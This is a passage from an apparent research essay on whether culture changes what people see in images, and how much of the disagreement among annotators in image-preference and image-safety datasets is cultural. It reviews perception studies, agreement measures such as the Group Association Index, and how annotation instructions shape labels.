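Eye-tracking offers a more direct measure. Merali (2005), in *Westerners and Easterners see the world differently*, reported a University of Michigan study in which Americans focused on the central objects in photographs while Chinese participants paid more attention to the whole image. But the difference may depend on what viewers expect to do with the picture. Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014), in *When Is Perception Top-Down and When Is It Not?*, recorded the eye movements of Canadian and Japanese students as they watched eight underwater animations. When the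 students only had to watch, the two groups divided their time between the fish and the background in much the same way. Other students knew beforehand that they would have to describe each animation for a minute. Among them, the Canadians looked longer at the fish and the Japanese looked longer at the background, although both groups still spent most of their time on the fish.

Senzaki and colleagues had made the fish brighter and faster than in the original experiment, which may have hidden a difference among the students who only watched. Still, being told to describe the animations clearly mattered. People seem to look for what they will need to say, which depends partly on where they learned to tell stories. An annotator who writes captions is in a similar position to the students who described the animations. An annotator who clicks on the better of two pictures also has a task, but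 it doesn't require putting the picture into words, and no one in these experiments did anything similar.

Grammar could also contribute. Tajima and Duffield (2010), in *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall*, proposed that the structure of Japanese predisposes its speakers to attend to context. They compared Japanese with Chinese speakers because the two languages have different grammars, while the theory of East Asian attention treats both groups alike. Senzaki and colleagues checked a simple version of this idea, based on word order within a sentence, by giving a sentence the same score whether it named the fish or the water first. The Japanese students still mentioned the background in their opening sentence more often, in an average of 4.57 of the eight descriptions, compared with 2.74 for the Canadians. Word order alone therefore doesn't explain the difference,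 but other features of the languages might.

Larger replications have found less evidence of cultural differences. *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks* (2022), a preregistered study by Cao, Carstensen and colleagues, repeated twelve tasks with adults online, including one in which people describe pictures from memory. Amir and Firestone report in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (2025) that the study failed to find the expected differences in most of the tasks and found the reverse in two. Another preregistered study, which compared American students with Asian international students in the United States, found little evidence of robust differences in three visual tasks. Developers should therefore check whether two annotator pools differ in attention rather than assume it from the annotators' nationalities.

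### Lines and shapes

Some psychologists have made the stronger claim that culture changes how people see simple lines. Their main evidence is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with ordinary arrowheads at its ends looks shorter than an equally long line whose arrowheads point inwards.

In the 1960s, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits reported tests of nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups, from residents of Evanston, Illinois, to San foragers in the Kalahari. Each person saw twelve versions of the Müller-Lyer figure and said which line was longer. According to Wikipedia's article *Müller-Lyer illusion*, the average error ranged from 1.4 percent of the line's length among the San to 20.3 percent in the most affected group, and the three groups of European descent were the most susceptible. The researchers suggested that people who live among square corners learn to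 see the arrowheads as the corners of rooms and buildings, and so misjudge the lines between them.

Amir and Firestone argue that the illusion is almost certainly not a product of culture. In one experiment they cite, guppies that had learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food chose the line that looks longer to people. In another, nine children in India had surgery for dense cataracts, apparently present from birth. When doctors removed their eyepatches two days later, all nine saw the illusion in every version they were shown. Henrich and colleagues, who had made Segall's survey a leading example of psychology's reliance on Western participants, objected that nine was a tiny sample and that the children might have had some sight earlier in life. Amir and Firestone reply that guessing would produce nine matching answers only one time in 512, and that the children could have made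 out little more than light, dark and nearby movement.

The experiments with fish and newly sighted children suggest that the illusion doesn't require a childhood among square corners. But surroundings could still make it stronger or weaker, so the quality of the original survey matters. Amir and Firestone find several problems with it:

- Segall's team excluded many people for suspicious patterns of answers, in some groups more than half. One such pattern was choosing the illusory line every time. With everybody included, the Zulu score would have been closer to those of the Western groups.
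- One tester admitted to an impulse to correct people who gave an unexpected answer.
- Most of the non-Western groups lived in rectangular houses. The Zulu, most of whom lived in round ones, were slightly more susceptible than average, while workers at a gold mine near Johannesburg were among the least susceptible.

In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers also reported the opposite pattern, with a stronger illusion among the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the jungles of India, than among English participants. These problems make the survey poor evidence that culture determines the illusion, though they don't prove that every group sees it equally strongly.

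Newer experiments in Namibia leave the wider question open. They used the Coffer illusion, a pattern in which people can see either rectangles or circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97 percent of American and British participants saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, while 96 percent of Himba participants from traditional villages saw only circles or saw circles first. According to blue News (2025), 81 percent of the American and British viewers saw only rectangles and 48 percent of the villagers saw only circles. So about half of the villagers could apparently see both shapes and differed from most Western viewers in which they saw first. Amir and Firestone suggest that this kind of difference may come from attention rather than a change in vision itself.

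A related preprint, *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, extends the comparison to several other figures. Rural Namibians often failed to see what was obvious to British and American viewers, and the reverse also happened. Schooling is one possible cause, although PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* describes a large study in which learning to read did not change how people saw illusions.

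A developer can learn little from these experiments about annotators in Istanbul and Chicago. Both groups work all day at rectangular screens, and their visual surroundings are probably more like each other's than like a Himba villager's. The experiments also tested what people saw in deliberately ambiguous patterns, not which of two ordinary pictures they preferred.

### Captions in different languages

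Captions might show whether people notice different things in ordinary pictures. In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) analysed human-written captions in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean for about 3,600 images. They translated all the captions into English and used a program to convert each one into a scene graph, a list of the objects, attributes and relations the caption mentions. For example, the scene graph for "a tired guest holds a glass" has two objects (guest and glass), one attribute (tired) and one relation (holds).

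Two people will describe a picture differently even in the same language. To allow for this, Ye and colleagues combined several captions of each image, counted repeated items once, and compared sets of captions in one language with sets in several. If language made no difference, both kinds of set would cover about the same amount. The single-language sets mentioned 2.98 different objects on average, while the mixed sets mentioned 4.35, or 46 percent more. The mixed sets also contained 66 percent more relations and 67 percent more attributes. Their range of emotional tone, which the team scored from the words used, was 53 percent wider.

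These large differences in what people wrote may not reflect differences in what they saw. Languages require speakers to mention different things. Ye and colleagues point out that English speakers can say someone "goes" somewhere, while Russian speakers have to choose a verb that also specifies details such as the means of transport. A Russian captioner may therefore mention something that an English captioner saw just as clearly but didn't need to say.

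The results for individual languages don't fit the theory of East Asian attention very well either. If East Asians pay more attention to relationships, they should mention more of them in their captions. Japanese captions contained the most relationships, 1.99 per set, but German came next with 1.94. Chinese had 1.71, and Korean had 1.59, barely more than English with 1.54. However, the captioners weren't typical of their countries. They could all read English and had seen the same example caption for style, which probably made their descriptions more alike.

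Ye and colleagues also tested LLaVA, a vision-language model that processes an image the same way whatever language it answers in. Its captions still varied by language. Sets of captions from several languages mentioned 24 percent more objects than sets from one language (5.93 compared with 4.78). Different captions therefore aren't enough to show that people see different things, and people presumably leave out some of what they see. But the result doesn't settle whether people do see differently, because their captions varied more than LLaVA's did, and a model trained on human writing may reproduce differences that began with where people looked.

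A more direct test would ask captioners about things they left out. If Korean and Japanese captioners could say equally well whether there was a lamp behind the sofa, their captions would differ because of what they thought worth mentioning.

Models learn habits of description, so these habits matter to developers even if everyone sees the same things. In one test, Ye and colleagues took image captions that a Google service had produced in seven languages and translated them into English. They trained a model on the captions translated from Japanese, then measured how closely its captions for new images matched the service's in content. It scored 0.27 against the captions translated from Japanese and 0.21 against those originally in English. Models trained on captions written by people also did best on the language they had learned from. Preference data could have a similar effect, since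 an annotator who prefers an answer that mentions the background may only be choosing the kind of description she is used to.

### Disagreements about value

Cultural differences in taste are easier to believe in than differences in basic vision. Even Amir and Firestone, who doubt that culture shapes basic vision, consider its influence on aesthetic preferences and food choices indisputable. But a difference in ratings can have several causes.

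In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) used ArtELingo, in which five English speakers and five Chinese speakers each chose an emotion for the same works of art. They kept works on which at least three of the five annotators in a language agreed. For some of these, speakers of one language chose a positive emotion and speakers of the other chose a negative one. For one work, the English speakers chose fear and the Chinese speakers chose contentment.

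The labels don't establish Ananthram and colleagues' conclusion that the annotators "perceived the art differently". One group may have noticed a threatening figure that the other missed. Both may have noticed it, but only one may have known that it was a guardian spirit. Or both groups may have understood the painting the same way and felt differently about it. The short explanations that annotators wrote for their choices would be better evidence. If explanations of "fear" and "contentment" named the same objects and gave them the same meaning, the disagreement would be about value.

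Few studies separate what people see from how they judge it. VOIR DIRE does, and it found that two annotator pools agreed on what was shown but not on its value. The evidence is strongest for differences in convention, because researchers can show people the same gesture, confirm that they all see the same hand movement, and record the different meanings they give it. Italians and Americans, for example, interpreted the cheek screw gesture differently. Differences in value are probably common too, but to demonstrate one, researchers must first establish that people agree on the meaning. For ordinary pictures, there is only weak evidence that people from different countries see different main objects, and somewhat better evidence that they sometimes attend to different details.

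### Questions that would separate the causes

Consider again the two wedding guests, one making the circle gesture in picture A and the other holding a glass in picture B. An annotation form could find out why someone chose the man with the gesture by asking these questions in order:

1. Which picture do you prefer?
2. What do you see in each picture? What is the man in picture A doing with his hand?
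3. What does that gesture mean here, if anything? (You may answer "I don't know".)
4. Would you mind seeing this picture? Would it be wrong to show it to wedding guests?
5. Some people in Turkey and Brazil find this gesture deeply offensive. Which picture do you prefer now?

Annotators give their preference first because Senzaki and colleagues found that people look at something differently when they expect to describe it. An annotator who didn't mention the hand until the form drew attention to it may have overlooked it. One who described the gesture, thought it meant "perfect", and changed her choice after reading the note didn't know about the insult. One who already knew about the insult and still preferred picture A may have different values from the people who rejected it. She may also think the insult doesn't apply because the man looks American, which is why the third question asks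 what the gesture means "here".

Some annotators will change their answer only because they take the note as a hint that they should. To estimate how many, a developer could give half of them an irrelevant note instead, perhaps about the style of the man's suit. Suppose 30 out of 100 people switch to picture B after reading about the gesture, and 10 out of 100 after reading about the suit. Missing knowledge would then account for about 20 of every 100 original choices, and a glossary would probably change about that many.

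## How much of the disagreement among annotators is cultural?

Follow-up questions are the best way to find out why people disagree, but most datasets contain only labels and a few facts about each annotator. Suppose an annotator in Istanbul and one in Chicago choose different pictures of a wedding guest making a gesture. One of them may have clicked without looking, or may like any picture with a drink in it. Or the two may have learned different meanings for the gesture.

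Labels alone can help to separate these causes. An annotator who clicks at random disagrees with everyone, and with her own earlier answers when she sees the same pictures a week later. An annotator with an unusual taste repeats her answers, but agrees no more with her compatriots than with foreigners. An annotator who has learned a convention agrees more with others who learned it. A researcher can therefore compare agreement within a group with agreement between the group and outsiders, then check whether randomly formed groups would differ as much.

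### Agreement within a group and with outsiders

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, combined the two kinds of agreement in one number, the Group Association Index:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

Agreement within the group is usually measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with outsiders uses a similar formula, but pairs each member with someone from outside the group. An index of 1 means that members agree with each other no better than with outsiders. A higher index means that the group shares something outsiders don't. An index below 1 means that members agree better with outsiders, perhaps because the group's name covers people who have little in common.

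Together, Meg, Owen and an exact copy of each had an alpha of only 0.38. The index for Meg and her copy is about 11, because their agreement is 1 with each other and about 0.09 with the other pair. If four people made unrelated mistakes, the index would be close to 1 for any pairing.

A small group can get a high index by chance. To check for this, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators, leave everyone's labels in place, and recalculate the index. If few of the shuffled groups reach the real group's index, chance is an unlikely explanation. They also correct for testing many groups at once, because about one in twenty would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance.

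The index is a ratio, so it can be high even when agreement is low. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied it to D3CODE, a collection of online comments that about 4,300 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. Annotators over 50 from China and culturally related countries had an index of 2.2, but their agreement was only 0.137 with each other and 0.061 with outsiders. For whole world regions, the index ranged from 1.00 to 1.36.

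Differences in how annotators answer can also look like disagreement about content. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) studied three people who labelled the emotions in Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One labelled only 184 of the 1,677 passages. On a scale from 0 to 1, this person's agreement with another annotator was 0.08 across the whole book and 0.39 on those 184 passages. Much of the apparent disagreement came from the passages this person left blank, although the 184 passages also seem to have been easier, since the other two annotators agreed more on them too.

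### Who finds a generated image harmful?

Rastogi and colleagues designed their dataset, DIVE, to compare groups of annotators. It contains 637 annotators' judgments of harm on 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and a generated image. The annotators belong to 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnic categories. All lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Each person judged about 50 pairs, and each pair received about 32 judgments.

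The prompts often look innocent, such as "a group of typical scientists", but the images may contain stereotypes (450 pairs), sexual content (300) or violence (250). Annotators used five-point scales to rate how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The team added five harmless pairs, including a photo of an Irish dog, to help identify careless annotators, whom they left out of the main results.

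Only a small part of the disagreement behind DIVE's low alpha of 0.24 was associated with demographics. When a Black and a White annotator of the same gender and generation judged images on the same topic, the Black annotator gave the higher score for personal harm with probability 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference and a tie counts as half. The probability was 0.55 for a woman compared with a man, and 0.503 for someone aged 18 to 27 compared with someone aged 44 or over.

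If the scores followed bell curves, a probability of 0.57 would mean that ethnicity accounted for about 1.5 percent of the variation in Black and White annotators' scores. This is only a rough estimate, because the most common answer was "not at all harmful" and the real scores don't follow bell curves. It also covers only a general tendency to give higher scores, and leaves out differences in how the groups rated particular images.

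When the question was about harm to other people, the probability for Black and White annotators fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The two groups apparently disagreed less about what might upset someone else than about what upset them personally. We would expect this if they knew many of the same conventions but valued the images differently, although people's guesses about others may be similar for other reasons.

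The Group Association Index divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. For Black annotators aged 18 to 27, these values were 0.326 and 0.235, giving an index of 1.38.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 18 to 27 | 0.326 | 0.235 | 1.38 |
| Black, 28 to 43 | 0.307 | 0.237 | 1.29 |
| Black, 44 and over | 0.241 | 0.226 | 1.06 |
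| White, 18 to 27 | 0.303 | 0.255 | 1.19 |
| White, 44 and over | 0.249 | 0.257 | 0.97 |
| East Asian, 44 and over | 0.189 | 0.227 | 0.83 |

The team calculated the index for 41 groups. After correction for multiple tests, the index was reliably above 1 for only three: Black annotators as a whole and the two younger groups of Black annotators. A developer who recorded only ethnicity would miss the difference between generations.

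The low index for older East Asian annotators is harder to interpret. The team filled this category from two options on the recruiting platform, "East Asian" and "Middle Eastern", so it may include people with family in Seoul and people with family in Cairo. Low agreement within the combined group doesn't show that either population lacks shared readings.

### What a panel of five would decide

Safety teams often collect only three to five judgments per image and average them. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by drawing five responses from one group and five from everyone else, then comparing the two verdicts. They repeated the draw 100 times and counted the pairs that one set of responses flagged and the other passed in at least half of the draws.

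Of the 450 stereotype pairs, panels of South Asian, Latinx and Black annotators each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5 or 6 percent) that the remaining annotators passed. White panels passed 17 stereotype pairs that the others flagged. For each type of pair, women flagged 9 to 14 that men passed.

Some of the 24 to 28 pairs may reflect the few people who responded rather than their ethnic group. DIVE has only about six responses per pair from each ethnic category, so a panel of five contained nearly the same people in every draw. The requirement of half the draws would be stricter with large populations. If two of them had the same opinions, a panel from one would flag an image and a panel from the other would pass it at most 25 percent of the time. The comparison between women and men is more reliable because it draws on about 16 responses from each.

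The team also compared the annotators with people trained in safety policy and with two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The majority of policy raters called 24 percent of the pairs unsafe, LlavaGuard flagged 34 percent and ShieldGemma flagged 25 percent. All three rated 68 percent of the stereotype pairs safe, compared with 38 percent of the sexual pairs and 35 percent of the violent ones. Judged by the annotators' most common score, all three missed a large share of the harmful stereotypes. Recognising a stereotype often requires knowledge of the people in the picture, which may be why the gap was widest for stereotypes.

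### Countries and random groups

DIVE can't show how people in different parts of the world disagree. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) compared annotators in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. It used 300 memes, which are pictures with short captions, each in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin versions. Native speakers checked the translations. The 445 annotators had spent most of their lives in the country they represented and identified with only its culture. At least five people from each country judged whether each meme was hate speech, and the majority decided that country's label.

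On average, any two of the five countries gave the same label to 74 percent of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most often (78 percent), and the United States and India least often (67 percent). All five agreed on 44 percent of the memes.

Two panels of five people will sometimes reach different verdicts by chance, even if they come from the same country. To measure this, Bui and colleagues drew two random panels for each meme from the annotators of all five countries, and repeated this 30,000 times. The random panels agreed on 79 percent of the memes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Agreement between pairs of countries was on average 5 points lower than this baseline, and agreement between the United States and India was 12 points lower. Three of the ten pairs, all three including Germany, didn't differ reliably from random panels.

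Countries disagreed on 26 percent of the memes and random panels on 21 percent. The 5-point difference leaves out some of the cultural disagreement, because the random panels also mixed people from different countries. If every American called a meme hateful and every Indian called it harmless, two panels from the same country would always agree about it, but two panels drawn from an equal mix of both countries would disagree half the time. That disagreement would be cultural, but it would count toward the baseline. Comparing two panels from the same country would be fairer, but it would take about ten annotators per country for each meme.

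People within a country also disagreed a good deal, with alphas ranging from 0.39 in Mexico to 0.47 in the United States. This is another reason not to treat a majority label as the country's opinion.

Some differences depended on local knowledge. One meme was a joke about arriving in Cologne just in time for New Year, and only the German panel called it hate speech. Many women reported sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, and the reports set off a bitter argument in Germany about refugees. Someone who doesn't know about this sees a harmless joke about a party.

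Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States why the American and Indian panels disagreed. About 85 percent of their explanations concerned cultural matters, such as social norms or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Another 10 percent concerned ambiguity or personal preference, and 5 percent concerned translation errors. These proportions probably overstate the role of culture, because the seven knew they were explaining a difference between two countries and would have looked for cultural reasons.

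Agreement also varied by topic. Countries agreed on 78 percent of the memes about religion but only 61 percent of those about transgender people. The United States and China agreed on 42 percent of the memes about transgender people, but those memes used only 3 of the 45 background pictures, so this figure is probably based on about 20 memes.

### How the choice of images changes the answer

Researchers who study disagreement usually look for images that cause it. Rastogi and colleagues took the pairs in DIVE from Adversarial Nibbler, a public collection of images that participants had submitted as unsafe and five policy raters had then judged. They gave priority to pairs on which the six people, the submitter and the five raters, were split. Pairs with two to four votes for "unsafe" made up about 17 percent of the original collection and 53 percent of DIVE. People would probably agree more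 often about ordinary images.

The selection also makes the policy raters look worse. For 366 of the 1,000 pairs, all five policy raters had called the image safe and only the person who submitted it had objected. The team favoured such pairs over ones that at least four of the five had called unsafe, so new annotators were more likely to find harms the policy raters had missed. The classifiers' verdicts played no part in the selection, so their failures on stereotypes are better evidence than the policy raters' failures.

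Selection matters even more in *ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of the emotions that 6,792 artworks evoke in native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic. Each annotator chose one of nine categories, such as awe, sadness or contentment, and the majority choice in each language group became that group's label. For a picture of a solitary person gazing at the moon, the Chinese label was sadness, while the English and Arabic labels were contentment.

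All three groups had the same majority emotion for only 924 artworks, or 13.6 percent. They had three different majority emotions for another 20.3 percent, and exactly two groups agreed on the remaining two thirds.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to culture because agreement was higher within the language groups than between them. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.31 within each language and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.088 between languages. Both statistics measure agreement corrected for chance, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the alpha is based on individuals' choices and the kappa on each group's majority choice. A majority vote cancels some carelessness and personal taste, so if language made no difference, the majorities should agree more than individuals do. In this respect, the comparison understates the difference between the groups.

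Removing images has the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues kept an artwork only if each language group had a majority emotion for it. Suppose the three annotators in a language group ignored the art and each picked one of nine emotions at random. At least two of them would match 31 percent of the time. If only the images with such a match were kept, two annotators in the same language group would agree on an image 36 percent of the time instead of 11 percent, and alpha would be about 0.28. Agreement between languages would stay at chance. The filter alone would make each language group look united and the groups look different from one another.

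The annotators clearly weren't choosing emotions at random. With three random choices in each language, only about 3 percent of images would get a majority in all three languages, whereas Chen and colleagues kept 1,864 of the 2,783 artworks they newly collected, after asking two more people wherever the first three had no majority. But an alpha calculated after the filter is a poor measure of how much people within each group agree. Most of the other artworks came from the older ArtELingo collection, in which only 43 percent of images had a majority emotion among English speakers and 40 percent among Arabic speakers. The filter removed images without a majority, which were the ones on which people with the same first language disagreed. The figure of 13.6 percent therefore doesn't measure how much of all disagreement about art is cultural.

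Some of the differences in emotion may also be slight, since an annotator who feels both awe and contentment has to choose one. In the Hemingway study by Öhman and colleagues, where people could give up to three emotions, the two most active annotators put the same emotion first for 42 percent of the passages but chose at least one emotion in common for 62 percent.

Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) went further in *Tears or Cheers?* and built a test entirely from situations likely to divide cultures. They asked language models to predict how speakers of seven languages would feel, and discarded every situation with identical predictions. From each set of similar situations, they kept the one with the largest predicted differences. Native speakers supplied the final labels. This is a good way to make a difficult test for AI models, but it can't show how much cultures disagree about everyday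 images.

### Can demographics predict a person's judgment?

If culture strongly shapes people's judgments, knowing a person's background should help predict those judgments. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using 147,297 ratings that 2,614 people gave to texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They trained a language model to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an ID number for the person.

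For annotators the model had seen in training, demographics improved the predictions slightly, and the annotator's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identification number made no further difference. For new annotators, demographics barely helped.

These results seem to conflict, since demographic information improved predictions for annotators the model had seen in training but not for new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of traits. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her. The model had learned the habits of individual annotators and little about their demographic groups.

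The study's annotators were all from the United States, which is an important limit for questions about culture. It also dealt only with text. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reached a different conclusion, that rich combinations of traits contribute substantially to predictions even where single traits don't. But Orlikowski and colleagues also used combinations, so the number of traits can't fully explain the difference.

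Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, used three collections of texts to measure how much of the variation in people's judgments of the same text each demographic trait could explain. The most any single trait explained was 6.2 percent in D3CODE, whose annotators came from 21 countries, and 1.7 and 2.6 percent in the other two collections. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

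Group membership can reverse a verdict even when it explains only about 6 percent of the variation in answers. Suppose 62.5 percent of one group call a picture offensive, and 37.5 percent of another, equally large group do. Group membership then explains 6.25 percent of the variation. Two people agree 53 percent of the time if they belong to the same group and 47 percent if they don't. Yet a majority vote would reject the picture in the first group and accept it in the second.

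Wang and colleagues explain this by splitting each judgment into three parts:

judgment = average for the text + shift for the person's group + personal remainder

When a researcher averages the judgments of n people from the same group, the variance from individual differences shrinks to 1/n of its original size, but the shift that the group's members share stays the same. Demographics can therefore be nearly useless for predicting one person's judgment and still matter for predicting the average judgment of a hundred people.

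In their experiments, giving language models each annotator's background hardly changed how well they predicted individual opinions. But averaging these predictions over all the annotators of a text gave a better estimate of the overall opinion. For models prompted without further training, the squared error fell from 0.191 to about 0.13. This doesn't prove that the models could predict what each group thinks. Without demographic information, they predicted that almost nobody would object to 37 percent of the texts, when this was true of only 17 percent. Mentioning the annotators' backgrounds may have helped partly by making the models' predictions more varied.

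Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, give another reason why broad group differences can be small. They analysed four collections of hateful or offensive texts and adjusted for people who give higher ratings to everything, since a few such raters can make their whole group look severe. After this adjustment, no demographic trait had a reliable effect by itself in the two collections they analysed in full. Their method deliberately shrinks small and uncertain effects, so it may have missed some.

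But background did matter in combination with the content. In D3CODE, about 40 percent of the reliable effects linked an annotator's characteristics to particular kinds of words. For example, women may give higher ratings to texts containing slurs about prostitution, though not to texts in general. But when Maurer and colleagues randomly split the D3CODE annotators into two halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. An effect involving Egyptian annotators' reactions to abusive words, for instance, appeared in only one half. A national difference found in one pool of annotators may therefore not appear in a second pool from the same country.

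*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that when people labelled tweets for sexism, differences between the tweets accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the labels, leaving at most 8 percent for demographics and everything else. Even so, the odds that an annotator from Africa would call a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group. If an annotator in the comparison group had a 50 percent chance of calling a tweet sexist, an African annotator would have had a chance of about 6 percent. Such a large difference adds little to the total variance if few African annotators took part.

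### The size of the cultural share

For individual judgments, the evidence suggests that any one group label, such as country or ethnicity, usually accounts for less than a tenth of the disagreement about an item. In the studies of text, the figure is about 6 percent or less, and the rough figure of 1.5 percent for Black and White annotators in DIVE is consistent with that. Nobody has made the same calculation for images across many countries, so the estimate for images is less certain. The rest includes personal taste, carelessness, different uses of the rating scale, and cultural differences that the recorded groups don't capture, such as those between regions of one country.

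Culture explains a larger share of the disagreement when majority votes are compared, because voting cancels some personal differences. In Bui and colleagues' study of memes, countries disagreed by 26 points, of which 5, or about a fifth, were beyond the disagreement between random panels. Between the United States and India, the share was 12 of 33 points, or a little over a third. Both shares are probably too low for memes of this kind, because the random panels were also multinational. They may be too high for ordinary pictures, because the memes dealt with religion, nationality, ethnicity and politics.

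An average can also hide a few images on which nearly all the disagreement is cultural. The MC-SIGNS panels for Turkey and Argentina gave opposite verdicts on the OK sign. Each panel was unanimous, so there was no disagreement within either one to attribute to personal taste.

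## Who supplied the labels that image models are trained on?

The MC-SIGNS team could detect the opposite verdicts on the OK sign in Turkey and Argentina only because it knew which part of the world each annotator came from. Most reward models for images learn from much larger datasets, whose creators recorded little about the people who made the choices. Most of what we know about those people comes from appendices, instruction sheets and, in one case, an unlisted YouTube video.

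### Four collections of image choices

The labels in *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) come from volunteers who used a web app that generated images on request. After each choice, the app replaced the rejected image with a new one. The team advertised the app on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and 6,394 users supplied 968,965 rankings. *FestDPO* (2026), a method for tuning fast image generators, uses a second version of the dataset with 851,293 pairs.

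In Pick-a-Pic, the people who chose the images had also written the prompts, so they knew what they had hoped to see. Other people found their choices hard to guess. Friends and colleagues of Kirstain et al. scored 68.0 percent when they tried, compared with 56.8 percent for random guessing. The scoring gave half a point for some ties.

In two other collections, different people wrote the prompts and judged the images. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) both used prompts from DiffusionDB, a public database of requests that people had typed into an image generator, and hired annotators to rank the images. The collection from *Human Preference Score v2*, called Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2), also includes captions of ordinary photographs among its prompts.

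Neither ImageReward nor HPD v2 reports where its annotators lived, but many of the judgments probably come from people in China. ImageReward's instructions mention machine translations of the prompts into Chinese and discuss nudity "in the Chinese cultural environment". HPD v2's instructions warn about mistranslated names, and its annotators earned 20 yuan an hour. The prompts come from a different group of people. Of those in DiffusionDB, 28.5 percent contain "artstation", the name of a website for digital artists. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove such words before generating images.

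Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, introduced a successor, HPD v3, which adds newer generators and real photographs.

| Collection | Size | Who chose | Country | What they judged | Source of each training label | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 968,965 rankings | 6,394 app users | Not reported | Personal preference | One user, with an anonymous ID | 68.0% (outsiders with users) |
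| ImageReward | 136,892 pairs | Annotators hired through a company | Not reported, probably China | Match to prompt, fidelity, harmlessness | One annotator, checked by an inspector | 65.3% (two annotators) |
| HPD v2 | 798,090 choices | 57 contractors | Not reported, probably China | Image quality first, then match to prompt | One annotator, without an ID | 78.1% (two annotators) |
| HPD v3 | 1.17 million pairs | Annotators who passed a test, plus users of the generator Midjourney | Not reported | Detail, artistry, aesthetics, match to prompt | 9 to 19 annotators, or one Midjourney user | 76.5% (average "convergence") |

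The agreement figures aren't comparable, because agreement depends on which images people compare. In HPD v2, annotators agreed 65.2 percent of the time when both images came from versions of Stable Diffusion, and 93.1 percent when one came from the newer version and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator.

Entry tests also raise agreement. Xu and colleagues rejected applicants who agreed too little with the researchers and the other annotators. To work on HPD v3, applicants had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. This excludes careless people, but it can also exclude careful people with different conventions. An applicant who agrees with the artists on 90 percent of pairs has a 96 percent chance of passing, while one whose taste is just as consistent but who agrees with them on only 70 percent has a 24 percent chance. Wu and colleagues were more lenient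 and could hire applicants with low scores who explained their decisions well.

Ma and colleagues then filtered the labels too, training only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' shared verdict exceeded 95 percent. This removes many pairs that people judged carelessly or whose images were equally good, but it would also remove a pair that two groups read in opposite ways.

Old labels stay in use for years. The training data for HPSv3, the reward model built on HPD v3, includes 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageReward, together almost a third of the total. HPSv3's scores therefore combine annotators' answers to several different questions.

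### How instructions decide which reading counts

Pick-a-Pic told users to "click the image you personally prefer" (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*). A Turkish user who dislikes the wedding guest's circle gesture can choose the picture of the guest with the glass. ImageReward's annotators had to consider whether each image matched the prompt, was true to life, and was harmless. Both pictures match the prompt and both may be well drawn, so the gesture would count against a picture only if the annotator treated it as a harm.

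Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces to see whether the wording of the question changed their answers. They told everyone that AI had generated all the faces, although half were real photographs. Some people ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Both groups tended to give higher ranks to faces they found attractive, even among the real photographs, but the tendency was stronger in the aesthetic group (p = 0.028). Asking about fidelity therefore seems to reduce the influence of personal taste without removing it. The study was small and didn't test cultural conventions.

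Annotation instructions can also introduce cultural conventions. As an example of low fidelity, ImageReward's guide gives a picture of someone eating noodles by hand, because people "eat noodles with utensils". The team probably had malformed images in mind, but people at a Filipino kamayan feast eat with their hands, and the food often includes noodles. A Filipino annotator who followed the guide would have to rate an accurate picture of such a meal as low fidelity.

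HPD v2's guide has a broader effect, because it ranks image quality above the match to the prompt. If one image is much more attractive, or the other is badly distorted, annotators should choose the better-looking image even when it matches the prompt less well. In one example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", a cleanly drawn cat with elf ears beats a blurry, misshapen one. Annotators should give more weight to the prompt when the two images look about equally good.

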